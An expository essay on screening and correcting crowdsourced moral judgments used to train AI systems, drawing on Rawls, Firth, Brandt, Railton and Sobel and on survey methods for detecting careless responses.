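# Correcting Human Moral Judgments Before Using Them as Evidence for AI Values

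## What raw moral judgments are and why they might need correcting

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often ask people for moral judgments and use the answers to decide how the systems should behave. The people may be survey respondents, players of an online game or workers paid by the hour. A *raw judgment* is the moral verdict that one of them gives, before anyone has screened or adjusted it. If a machine has to act on some view of right and wrong, a view that many people hold seems a better choice than the private opinions of its engineers. But people answer carelessly, lack relevant facts, play favorites and contradict themselves. Several philosophers and computer scientists therefore want to correct the judgments before anyone treats them as evidence about what values an AI should have. Their proposals raise technical problems of survey design and statistics, as well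 as an old philosophical problem, because nobody can call a moral judgment faulty without some idea of what a good one would be.

### Where the judgments come from

Much of the data consists of choices between two outcomes. In the Moral Machine, an online game, players decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces another example, from a study of who should get a scarce kidney. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. Either would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, and the respondent has to pick one.

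A single choice reveals little, but a few dozen let a researcher estimate how heavily the respondent weighs each feature. A later paper from an overlapping team, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, does this with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ β_F × (A_F − B_F)

P(A) is the probability that the respondent picks patient A, A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on a feature F, and β_F is the respondent's weight on that feature. If the weights were 0.05 for each working hour, 0.5 for each dependent and 0.2 for each year of waiting, the sum for the pair above would be −1.0 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, which gives a 79 percent chance of choosing A. In practice, the researcher finds the weights that best fit the respondent's answers and can then use them to predict choices between patients the respondent never saw. In this example, the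 formula treats the remaining 21 percent chance of choosing B as random variation.

Other collections label short texts as right or wrong. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples. For its short everyday items, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Several workers then relabeled each item, and the researchers discarded items with low agreement. The labels assume ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might do it for good reason. The researchers also avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment. A *consensus filter* is a rule that keeps an item only if enough raters gave it the same label, and labels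 that have passed through one are no longer strictly raw.

Majority voting has a similar effect. Delphi, a model that returns a moral verdict on any short description of an act, learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank collection. According to Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Delphi's makers took the majority vote of three crowd workers as the correct answer. Not all of the verdicts are moral ones. For example, Delphi's answer on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad." Both collections are still used, for instance in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) also uses the majority vote of three annotators as its reference label, though the annotators were also asked which moral principle lay behind each verdict.

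The data with the most direct effect on commercial chatbots are ratings of the chatbots' own answers. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid raters rank several answers to the same prompt by some criterion, such as harmlessness. Where more than one person rated an answer, the developers combine the rankings. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict how any new answer would score, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. A rater who prefers one answer may be reacting to its ethics, its accuracy or its tone, so the rankings mix moral judgments with other kinds. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to separate these with CoVal, a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit statements of the values behind people's preferences.

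### Four faults

Each session of the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues contained 60 pairs of patients. Around the fortieth pair, a respondent who wants to finish may stop paying attention and start clicking on whichever patient appears on the left. Those clicks carry no moral information.

Ignorance of facts is a different problem, because respondents who lack the facts still mean the answers they give. The best-known example comes from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it. He wrote that they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if they were better informed.

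*How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, illustrates bias with a transplant surgeon who is woken by a phone call at 3 a.m. A donor has died, and the surgeon has a few minutes to choose a recipient before the kidney becomes unusable. The surgeon presumably likes some of the patients more than others, and may choose a favorite without noticing. The surgeon is also groggy and has had no time to read the charts, so several faults can affect the same decision. Bias in this broad sense includes racial prejudice, favoritism toward friends, and any other influence from a feature that should not count.

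The fourth fault is inconsistency. When Keswani and colleagues showed 404 people the same pairs of patients several times over up to two weeks, respondents departed from their own earlier answers between 6 and 20 percent of the time, on average, depending on the pair. If there is a right answer, they cannot have been right both times. But a reversal is not always a defect, because someone may have thought about a hard case and come to a new view. A record of choices alone rarely shows whether the cause was reflection or fatigue.

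Using many raters solves only some of these problems. Suppose each of three raters has a 70 percent chance of labeling an item correctly, independently of the others. The majority is then correct 78 percent of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as more raters are added, a result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. But if a common prejudice, or a false belief that everyone has picked up from the same source, lowers each rater's chance to 40 percent, the majority of three is correct only 35 percent of the time, and adding raters lowers its accuracy further. Random clicking makes a result less clear without reversing it. Averaging doesn't remove errors that people share, which is why the proposals to correct moral data focus so heavily on ignorance and bias.

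### Three remedies

*Screening* removes respondents or answers that fail some standard. *Correction*, in the narrow sense, keeps the respondents and estimates how they would have answered without the fault. The remaining option is to ask people again under better conditions, such as with more time or with the facts available.

An invented example shows how these differ. A hundred people choose between options A and B. Eighty pay attention, and 64 of them choose A. The other 20 click at random and split 10 to 10, so the raw result is 74 percent for A. A researcher who can identify the random clickers may drop them, leaving 64 out of 80, or 80 percent. A researcher who knows only that a fifth of the answers are random can calculate the same figure: (0.74 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.80. A third researcher brings the 20 back on another day and gets them to read the question. If 16 of them then choose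 A, the 80 percent figure holds. If only 5 do, true support among the hundred is 69 percent, and the raw figure was closer to the truth than either corrected one. Screening and statistical correction both rely on the assumption that faulty respondents would answer like the others if the fault were removed, and only the third method tests that assumption.

The choice of remedy depends partly on what is wrong with the judgment. Researchers mostly handle inattention by screening respondents. Keswani and colleagues put two *attention checks* in every session, questions that detect people who are not reading, and excluded everyone who failed either one, which cut their sample from 1,410 people to 1,227. To correct for ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest, as part of a larger scheme for allocating kidneys, giving respondents no information, some, a moderate amount or a great deal,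 and measuring how much their judgments change. The researcher can then predict what uninformed respondents would have said with more information. To correct for bias, they would hide features such as race from respondents, though they concede that a postal code may still reveal race. They would then compare how often otherwise similar Black and white patients get the kidney, and adjust for any remaining gap. At the time of writing, they had not tested all of these suggestions.

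Statistical correction and re-asking are both forms of what philosophers call *idealization*, which means replacing the judgments people made with those they would make under better conditions. Screening instead excludes some people's judgments, without estimating what anyone would have said.

### Votes and evidence

Whether a remedy is legitimate depends on what the judgments are for, and Coyne points out that developers seldom say. On one view, raters have authority, like a small legislature, and their verdict gives developers a reason to act because of who the raters are, not because they are likely to be right. On another, raters supply evidence, and a judgment counts only to the extent that it reliably indicates something else.

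If moral judgments are treated as votes, researchers have little room to correct them. They may discard random clicks, as an election official may set aside a blank ballot, because neither expresses a view. But they may not discard a judgment because the rater misunderstood the issue, or replace it with the one the rater would have given if better informed, just as an official may not discard or rewrite the ballot of a citizen who misunderstood the tax system. Briefing raters and asking them again is easier to justify, provided the briefing is fair, because the raters still make the decision. On Coyne's account, a group of raters can claim authority only if it is a random or representative sample of the public, so it loses that claim if researchers remove members for disagreeing with the designers or with each other.

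If the judgments are instead evidence about what is right, researchers don't have to treat them equally. They can give some respondents more weight than others, drop the unreliable ones and adjust the rest for known errors, as a court discounts the testimony of a witness who was half asleep. An idealized judgment may then be better evidence than any judgment a real person has given.

Evidence about what people value is an awkward case in between. Removing random clicks plainly improves the estimate. Removing the effects of ignorance improves it only if the target is some deeper set of values that the ignorance hides, because the public's present opinion includes that ignorance. The meaning of disagreement also depends on the target. If there is a correct answer, a 60–40 split suggests that many people have made a mistake, and a majority label may be a sensible summary. If the target is a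 community's standards, the split is itself the finding, and Coyne argues that developers should keep the percentage. A consensus filter does little harm in ETHICS, which was meant to contain uncontroversial items, but on a contested topic it would remove the disagreement that a study of public values is meant to measure.

Projects easily shift from one use of people's judgments to another. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, reasoning that no single institution should define ideal behavior for everyone. That reasoning suggests the answers are votes, but the company then compared them with its own rulebook, the Model Spec, and adopted changes where the two disagreed, which is closer to taking advice. Talat and colleagues find a more serious shift in Delphi, a program that answers moral questions. Its makers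 presented it as a description of people's moral views, but the critics argue that answering "it's wrong" to a user's question is prescriptive, and that an average of existing opinions cannot replace the debate through which a society revises its ethics.

### Competence and performance

Defenders of correction draw on linguistics to answer the charge that they are tampering with people's views. Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, the largely unconscious knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence and gets the verb wrong still knows English grammar, so a linguist describing that grammar ignores the slip. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose treating morality the same way. On their view, a person's morality consists in the judgments that person would make if ignorance, inattention, confusion,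 excessive emotion and bias did not interfere. The philosopher John Rawls had already drawn the parallel. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, explains that for Rawls, competence is reflected in "considered judgments," those that people make under favorable conditions, though Rawls allowed that even these contain some distortions.

If the analogy holds, correction recovers views people already hold rather than imposing new ones. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that people already accept the relevant standards, since they readily accuse their opponents of ignorance and bias, even if they are slower to suspect these faults in themselves.

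Phelan, however, raises a difficulty in a review of Mikhail's book *Elements of Moral Cognition*. Native speakers overwhelmingly agree about which sentences are grammatical, so a linguist can usually tell a slip from a rule, but people often disagree about moral cases. In one of Mikhail's cases, a runaway train is heading for five workers, and Ned can divert it onto a side track where it will kill a heavy man, whose body will slow it down. Only 52 percent of participants thought this impermissible. In a second case, a large object behind the man slows the train, so his death is a side effect and not the means of rescue, and 62 percent thought it permissible for Oscar to throw the switch. Mikhail takes the more common answer in each case to be the considered one. The two answers then fit the traditional principle of double effect, which forbids killing as a means but sometimes allows it as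 a side effect. But this treats nearly half of the participants in Ned's case as having misspoken, which the percentages give no reason to believe.

Thomas Nagel also objected to Rawls's analogy, arguing that whatever native speakers agree on is English, whereas people can agree in condemning an act that is not wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can concede some of this without giving up their view. They treat idealized judgments only as evidence of whether acts are right or wrong, not as what makes them so, and evidence can mislead. Phelan's objection is harder to answer. The analogy is most convincing for mistakes that people would take back as soon as someone pointed them out, like misreading a question, and least convincing where they would stand by what they said.

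### Who sets the standard

Every correction requires a standard of good judgment, which the data do not provide. Someone has to decide how much attention is enough, which facts a respondent should know, which features of a patient are irrelevant, and when two cases are so similar that judging them differently is contradictory.

Sometimes the designers openly supply the standard. When OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human rankings, its researchers compared the applicants' judgments with their own and tended to turn away those who agreed less than 75 percent of the time. Coyne classes this as a further role for raters, in which they extend the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, rather than voting or providing evidence. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. This is coherent as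 long as nobody later presents the result as the public's views.

The harder cases are those in which the standard looks neutral. In the preliminary surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report, the vast majority of participants agreed that race, religion and wealth should not influence who gets a kidney, and almost all agreed that time on the waiting list should. They disagreed about whether a record of violent crime should matter. A respondent who ranks a former prisoner last may be showing a prejudice, which the researcher ought to remove, or a belief about what people deserve, which the researcher ought to keep. Everyone accepts the general rule against bias, but it doesn't determine which of these the ranking shows. Whoever decides takes a side in the moral dispute that the survey was meant to inform. The central question about all these methods is therefore who chooses the standard,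 and how much of the corrected result comes from that choice rather than from the respondents.

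## Philosophical standards for which judgments count

Philosophers were specifying whose moral judgments deserve trust long before anyone collected such judgments online. They require that a judge know the facts, think about the question, have nothing to gain and avoid self-contradiction, and these requirements overlap a good deal with the filters researchers now apply. These philosophers try to identify good judgments by how people reach them rather than by what they conclude, because anyone who defines a good judge as a person who reaches the right verdicts must already know those verdicts, and so doesn't need the judge.

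### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls looked for a reasonable method of deciding which of several conflicting interests should prevail. His model was inductive logic, where logicians can discover the rules for weighing evidence by studying how sensible people weigh it. He hoped to discover principles of justice in the same way, by studying how sensible people settle such conflicts. He called these people competent moral judges and defined them by four traits.

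A competent judge needs normal intelligence, as measured by intelligence tests. Rawls did not want to require much more than that, because he thought ordinary people had moral insight as well as brilliant ones. The judge must know what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and the facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, which means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, staying open to new arguments, and trying to discover and allow for one's own prejudices. The last and most demanding trait is sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, which comes partly from experience and partly from imagination. The judge has to consider each person's interest as carefully as if it were the judge's own, and may not assume that something is worth little to others because it is worth little to the judge.

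Rawls deliberately left moral verdicts out of this list. He wanted to count it in a principle's favor that competent judges apply it intuitively, and their doing so would not support the principle if he had defined them as people who accept it. Another reason was that intelligence, knowledge and an open mind help people find things out in any field. Ideologies, by contrast, reserve moral insight for a particular race or class, although membership has no known connection with gaining knowledge. Rawls conceded that his tests were vague and would leave some people unclassified.

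Since even a competent judge can judge badly, Rawls added seven conditions on the judgments themselves:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain personally.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one and not especially difficult.
4. The judge has inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
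5. The judge feels certain of the verdict.
6. The verdict is stable, in that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
7. The verdict is intuitive, in that the judge did not reach it by deliberately applying an ethical principle.

The seventh condition protects the method from circularity. A utilitarian who works out each answer by adding up happiness cannot offer those answers as independent support for utilitarianism. The condition still allows an intuitive verdict to follow a long inquiry.

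The third condition would disqualify most of the data that AI developers use, including the Moral Machine and the kidney surveys, because the crashes and patients in them are hypothetical. Rawls also preferred familiar problems because people have had a chance to reflect on them, and few Moral Machine players can have reflected on runaway self-driving cars.

The sixth is in effect a consensus filter. If a third of the competent judges decide a case one way, a third decide it the other way and the rest cannot say, Rawls discards all their judgments, reasoning that nobody should be confident of a verdict that competent people dispute. Mikhail kept the narrow majority's answer in the case of Ned and the heavy man, whereas Rawls's rule would discard the answers on both sides. This is the only condition that depends on which verdicts people reach. It doesn't favor any particular answer, but it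 removes a judgment because of what other people decided, however carefully the judge reached it.

After collecting the considered judgments, the philosopher looks for an "explication," a set of principles that would reproduce them case by case if a competent person consciously applied it. Matching the judgments is the first of four tests. Competent judges should also come to accept the principles after open discussion, and the principles should help to settle current disputes, such as how to justify punishment. Finally, when a principle conflicts with a judgment, people should sometimes keep the principle and reject the judgment. For example, people often blame others for traits that those others could not have changed even if they had chosen to. Many withdraw the judgment when reminded of the rule that nobody deserves blame for such traits. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential,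 to find a mistaken belief or bias that explained the original error.

Rawls did not convene any judges. He proposed seven principles of justice and illustrated some of them with freedom of thought. His data were the conclusions that moralists and jurists seemed to have settled on. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, complains that the outcome was more doctrinaire than such a method should have allowed. The complaint shows how easily a theorist can describe an impartial panel and then answer for it, though it does not show that the traits Rawls required of judges are wrong.

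### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls gives a shorter test in his later book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a judgment counts as considered if the person is able to decide correctly (being reasonably well informed, for example), has the opportunity to do so (not being frightened or upset) and wants to do so (having nothing to gain from a particular answer). Rawls also discards judgments that people make hesitantly.

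Joseph Raz objected to that last rule. Hesitation suggests that a judgment may not survive reflection, but it is no reason to discard the judgment beforehand. For example, someone with far-right convictions might feel a faint, uncertain pull toward equality. The rule would discard that pull but keep the convictions, even though further thought might have strengthened the pull. A survey that gives more weight to confident answers runs the same risk.

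A person reaches *reflective equilibrium* by starting with considered judgments about cases and adjusting these judgments and general principles to each other until they fit. Suppose a respondent gives a kidney to the younger patient in nine cases out of ten. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, the respondent looks for a principle that fits these judgments, perhaps that a kidney should go wherever it adds the most years of life, and corrects the tenth as a slip. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, the respondent also considers rival principles, such as first come, first served, the arguments for each, and relevant theories from psychology, economics and other fields. All ten judgments are then open to revision. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added that these background theories need some independent support, because a theory believed only because it confirms the original judgments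 gives them no further support.

Rawls endorsed wide reflective equilibrium, though he doubted that anyone could reach it. He also accepted that two people, or one person at different times, might arrive at different results.

Reflective equilibrium is hard to combine with screening judgments in advance. Some philosophers, including Kelly and McGrath, would admit only justified judgments at the start, but most defenders of the method refuse. They argue that filtering in advance requires standards of justification, and often of morality, that may conflict with the theory the process eventually supports. T. M. Scanlon says the method rules out excluding any class of considered judgments beforehand. This is reasonable for a philosopher who has years to reflect and can remove errors later. But a crowdworker spends a few seconds on a label, which then goes into the training data, and never sees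 it again. Either someone filters the labels at the start, or researchers later reflect on the respondents' behalf and reach an equilibrium that is the researchers' own. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) proposes this kind of reflection on respondents' behalf for policy.

### Firth's ideal observer

Rawls's judges are ordinary people judging under favorable conditions. Roderick Firth set a much higher standard in a 1952 article. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe his *ideal observer* as having six traits. It is omniscient about non-ethical facts and "omnipercipient," meaning it can picture all of those facts and use them simultaneously. It is disinterested, with no stake in who comes out ahead, and dispassionate, meaning free of feelings such as jealousy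 or a special love for one of the parties. It is also consistent, and otherwise normal.

Firth requires his ideal observer to know everything, even facts that seem irrelevant, such as the boiling point of lead when judging a broken promise. If he had required only knowledge of the morally relevant facts, he would have needed a test of moral relevance, which would already contain part of a moral theory. A survey can't give respondents every fact, so researchers have to choose. A researcher who leaves a patient's criminal record out of a survey on kidney allocation has in effect decided that it is irrelevant, and one who includes it invites respondents to use it. Giubilini and Savulescu face the same problem with their proposed advice program, which is modeled on Firth's observer but can't gather every fact. They let the user's own values determine which facts matter. The program can then work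 out what the user's principles imply, but not whether those principles are good.

Jonathan Harrison raised two objections to Firth. The first is that no ideal observer exists, so nobody can consult one. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that people can still get closer to the ideal. The second is that Firth's list of the observer's traits leaves out emotion, although feelings seem to play a large part in human moral judgment. They reply that an emotion matters for the function it performs, which something else might perform better. This reply is less convincing for sympathy. Rawls wanted his judges to know what an interest means to the person who has it, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this without some capacity to feel it.

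### Making an act wrong, or showing that it is

Firth used the ideal observer to explain what moral statements mean. On his view, calling an act wrong means saying that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, presumably with disapproval. The observer cannot be mistaken, because there is no moral fact beyond its reaction.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make a weaker claim, treating an ideal observer's disapproval only as evidence that something is wrong. They claim that such an observer should know what is wrong if anyone does. They also reduce the observer's required traits to three: being informed, rational and impartial.

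A researcher might claim that an ideal observer's disapproval makes acts wrong, or only that it is evidence that they are wrong. The first claim requires a description of the ideal that is exactly right and yields an answer to every question, and it fails if two ideal observers disagree. If the disapproval is only evidence, such disagreement is a familiar problem, like conflicting testimony from two good witnesses, and even a rough approximation to the ideal has some value.

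But the weaker claim, unlike the stronger one, requires a reason to think that these traits lead people toward the truth. (David Enoch has argued that without an independent truth to track, there is little reason to idealize.) Rawls's appeal to what helps inquiry in general is a plausible reason, but it can't be tested the way a doctor checks a thermometer against a more accurate one, because nobody has a set of known moral answers against which to check informed and impartial respondents.

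### Full information

A related family of theories concerns what is good for a person rather than what is right. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage will be unhappy. If a person's good were simply getting what she wants, the marriage would be good for her. On *full-information accounts*, her good depends instead on what she would want if she knew everything relevant.

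Richard Brandt's 1979 version tests desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts vividly to mind, without praise, pressure or value-laden language to influence the result, and a desire is rational if it survives. A smoker's craving might fade after he repeatedly and vividly imagines lung disease, but if it didn't, Brandt would have to call it rational. Brandt's standard is less demanding than Firth's because he limited the facts to those available in the person's own day.

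Peter Railton saw that what a fully informed person wants may be a poor guide to what is good for an uninformed one. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the showtimes, but a fully informed version of that person already knows them and has no desire to look. In 1986, Railton therefore treated the informed self as an adviser, identifying a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning.

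Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, asks how the adviser can convert its own tastes into advice. An adviser who has sampled all the world's wine prefers an expensive bottle, but its unsophisticated counterpart would get too little pleasure from the bottle to justify the price. To advise against buying it, the adviser must already know what makes the counterpart better off, which is what the theory is meant to explain. Railton cannot solve this by requiring the adviser to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, so the definition of well-being would again be circular.

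### Comparing lives from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable because some lives can be judged only by living them. To compare the life of a village farmer who has never wanted to leave with that of a surgeon in a large city, a fully informed adviser would have to know both from the inside. If the adviser lives as the surgeon first and remembers it, it never learns what the village is like for someone who has known nothing else. If it instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, it will have an outlook that neither the farmer nor the surgeon had, and may misjudge both lives.

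On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe three further worries from the same article. The process might drive the adviser insane. After experiencing so many excellent lives, the adviser might decide that its limited counterpart would be better off dead. And because a person's outlook changes, the informed version of someone today may give different advice from the informed version of the same person next year.

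Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) illustrates it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating each life takes a certain sort of person, and an adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference. Rosati also denied that such an adviser would have authority. If it has empathy that the person it advises lacks, that person may care as little about its advice as someone who hates chocolate cares about the cravings of an imaginary chocolate lover.

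Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers the question of authority by arguing that people's existing motives include ideals about what sort of person to be. An unsympathetic person who wishes to be kinder therefore already has a reason to listen to their fully informed judgments, but the argument doesn't cover anyone who has no such wish.

On the comparison of lives, Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that the adviser is very hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. Anton Tupa denies that the adviser has to live each life, because he doubts that knowing what an experience is like is a way of evaluating it. Stephen Campbell has the adviser compare lives two at a time and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument and finds a hidden premise that the adviser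 must never err. Without that premise, the adviser may work from incomplete information and sometimes contradict itself, as human judges do.

crazy88 and the co-author propose replacing the single adviser with a parliament. A computer would simulate many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and let them vote and bargain. No member has to hold every life in mind, so the proposal avoids the problems of amnesia and possible insanity, and voting lets members who disagree reach a decision. But no member can compare all the lives either, somebody has to choose the members, and those who have known much better lives might still vote against the person's ordinary one.

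Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) is the most recent reply and concedes the most to critics. It rejects the requirement of complete information as untenable and defends preferences that are merely "informed," meaning those people can form from accurate information and careful thought. How much information is enough may vary with the person and the choice.

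Sobel and Rosati raise strong objections to defining what is good for someone in terms of full information. Their objections are much weaker against a researcher who tells respondents ten facts about kidney disease and treats their new answers as better evidence than their earlier ones. But that researcher has to decide which facts are relevant, a question Firth had tried to avoid by requiring all the facts.

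### What a survey can measure

The traits on these lists differ greatly in how well a questionnaire can detect them.

| Trait | Who asks for it | What a survey can record |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the facts | Rawls, Firth, Brandt, Railton | Answers to a factual quiz |
| Careful inquiry | Rawls | Time taken, background material opened |
| No stake in the outcome | Rawls, Firth | Declared interests |
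| Certainty | Rawls | Self-rated confidence |
| Stability or consistency | Rawls, Firth | Answers to repeated and similar cases |
| Open mind, awareness of own bias | Rawls | Mostly self-description |
| Sympathy, vivid imagination | Rawls, Firth, Railton | Relevant experience, self-description |

Even the easier measurements are indirect. A respondent who takes four minutes over a question may have spent three of them doing something else. Still, the researcher can set a threshold for time, knowledge or financial interest without looking at anyone's moral verdict, as Rawls required.

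A researcher could assess wisdom, the ability to give each consideration its proper weight, only by looking at the weights people actually give, and would then be selecting respondents for their conclusions. Sympathy is a little easier to assess, because a survey can ask whether someone has been seriously ill or cared for a person who was. But the researcher can't tell from the data whether the respondent imagined the position of both patients before choosing between them.

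The imbalance can make a filter defeat its purpose. Rawls wanted judges who had nothing to gain and understood what each side stood to lose. The people who know most about life on dialysis are patients waiting for a kidney, and nobody has a larger stake in who gets one. Researchers can identify that stake with a single question, but they have no question that measures the patients' understanding. A filter built from the measurable traits will therefore exclude the patients and keep a healthy person who has never thought about dialysis, as long as that person passes the quiz and doesn't rush.

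## Survey methods: detecting careless and automated answers

Someone who hasn't read a question can't judge it. *Careless responding* means answering without reading or thinking about the question. Researchers have better tools for detecting it than for most other faults in moral judgments, but many don't use them. *Practices in Data-Quality Evaluation* covers 3,298 psychology articles from 2022 that relied on online questionnaires. In 55 percent of them, the researchers didn't check data quality at all, and in another 24 percent they ran only one check.

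### How the detectors work

The simplest detector is an *instructed-response item*, an instruction to choose a particular answer, such as "Please select 'strongly disagree' here." Anyone who reads it can pass, but someone clicking at random will also pass one time in five on a five-point scale, and half the time when there are only two options.

Kidney surveys use a similar two-option check. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions of 60 pairs each. In two pairs per session, one patient stood to lose years of life from the transplant, which is impossible, so an attentive person would presumably choose the other. The researchers discarded every session in which a participant failed either check. But a person who clicked at random on every pair would still pass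 both checks in a quarter of sessions, and someone whose mind wandered and who guessed on a third of the pairs would pass both about 69 percent of the time.

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, introduced a harder test. It looks like an ordinary question, such as which sports people play, but the text above tells them to ignore the question and click on the title. The crucial cue is inside a long instruction (Kung et al., 2018), so a person who skims instructions but reads the questions will fail. The failure rate was 14 percent among supervised students, 29 percent in a similar unsupervised group, and 46 percent in a later sample of 213 people at New York University. The effect of supervision suggests that the test measures effort, but failing it does not show that a person answered the whole survey at random.

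Response times can help detect careless answers without adding a question to the survey. In the New York sample, people who failed the check finished the study in 153 seconds on average, against 191 for those who passed. Individual times are harder to interpret, because a slow respondent may be thinking or distracted. Boerstler and colleagues removed answers whose times were more than three standard deviations from the mean. For one contested pair, the mean was 9.8 seconds and the standard deviation 10.2. Applied to that pair, the same rule would set the upper cutoff at about 40 seconds and the lower one below zero, so it could remove slow answers but not one-second clicks. It may also remove some of the most thoughtful answers, since people tended to take longer over contested pairs than over easy ones.

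Long runs of identical answers reveal people who click in the same place every time. If the researcher randomizes which patient appears on the left, an attentive respondent will choose the left-hand patient in 15 pairs in a row only about once in 33,000 attempts. But on a list of acts to label as right or wrong, 15 identical answers are not evidence of carelessness if all 15 acts are wrong. Checking for long runs also misses people who alternate between left and right.

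Adam Meade and Bartholomew Craig compared many such methods in *Identifying Careless Responses in Survey Data* (2012), including some that use only a person's ordinary answers. A consistency index compares answers to questions that ask nearly the same thing, or its opposite. Oppenheimer and colleagues had a scale of this sort in their study, which measured how much people enjoy thinking. Answers to its positively and negatively worded items had a correlation of −0.57 among people who passed the check, and only −0.28 among those who failed. An outlier index instead measures how far a person's whole set of answers lies from the average, allowing for the way answers usually go together:

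D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of the person's answers, m is the list of average answers, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each answer varies and which answers rise and fall together. Meade and Craig found that random clicking and patterned clicking require different indices to detect them. In a long survey of undergraduates, they classed 10 to 12 percent as careless.

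Outlier indices are risky in moral research because they can flag sincere answers. A respondent who thinks that lying is always wrong but that stealing from the rich is fine will have a high D² and may be sincere. Consistency indices carry a milder risk of the same kind, because the researcher has to decide which moral questions are equivalent. An instructed-response item avoids the problem, since passing it requires no moral opinion. Asking people whether they tried is less useful. In the New York sample, those who failed the check rated their motivation at 5.5 out of 9, and those who passed rated theirs at 5.6.

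### The arithmetic of random answers

Suppose that a share c of respondents answers a yes–no question at random, and that a share π of the others says yes. The survey will then show

observed support = (1 − c)π + c/2

If c is 0.2, a true 90 percent is measured as 82 percent, and a true 2 percent as 11.6 percent. The error equals c(½ − π), so it is zero at 50 percent and grows toward either extreme. Relative to their true size, rare views are distorted most. The 90 percent majority shrinks by less than a tenth, but the 2 percent minority appears almost six times its true size, and 86 percent of its apparent members never considered the question. If one respondent in nine appears to approve of some atrocity, the number who actually approve may therefore be very small.

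Random answers also make people seem to care less about each feature of a patient than they do. In the earlier kidney example, the weighted differences added up to 1.3, which gave patient A a 79 percent chance of getting the kidney. If a fifth of the pooled answers are random, A's share falls to 73 percent, and a researcher working backward from that figure would estimate the sum at about 1.0. A much stronger preference, with a sum of 4, would come out at about 2, so a model that learns from such data will underestimate people's strongest preferences the most.

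A researcher who knows c can turn the formula around:

π = (observed support − c/2) / (1 − c)

For the rare view, (0.116 − 0.1) / 0.8 recovers the true 2 percent. But the result depends heavily on c, which must be estimated with an imperfect detector. An estimate of 0.15 gives 4.8 percent, more than twice the true figure, and an estimate of 0.25 gives an impossible −1.2 percent. The correction also requires careless people to choose yes and no equally often. If 80 percent of them click "yes" because it comes first, observed support is 17.6 percent and the formula returns 9.5 percent. Showing "no" first to a random half of the respondents fixes this.

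The assumption that careless people would have answered like everyone else if they had paid attention is harder to check, but Oppenheimer and colleagues found a way. Participants imagined wanting a cold soda on a beach and stated the most they would pay for one. Half read that the soda would come from a run-down grocery store, and half read that it would come from a fancy resort. In the first experiment, people who passed the attention check offered about a dollar more for the resort's soda, while those who failed showed no significant difference. Those who failed might have missed the two or three words that distinguished the versions, or they might not have cared where a soda comes from.

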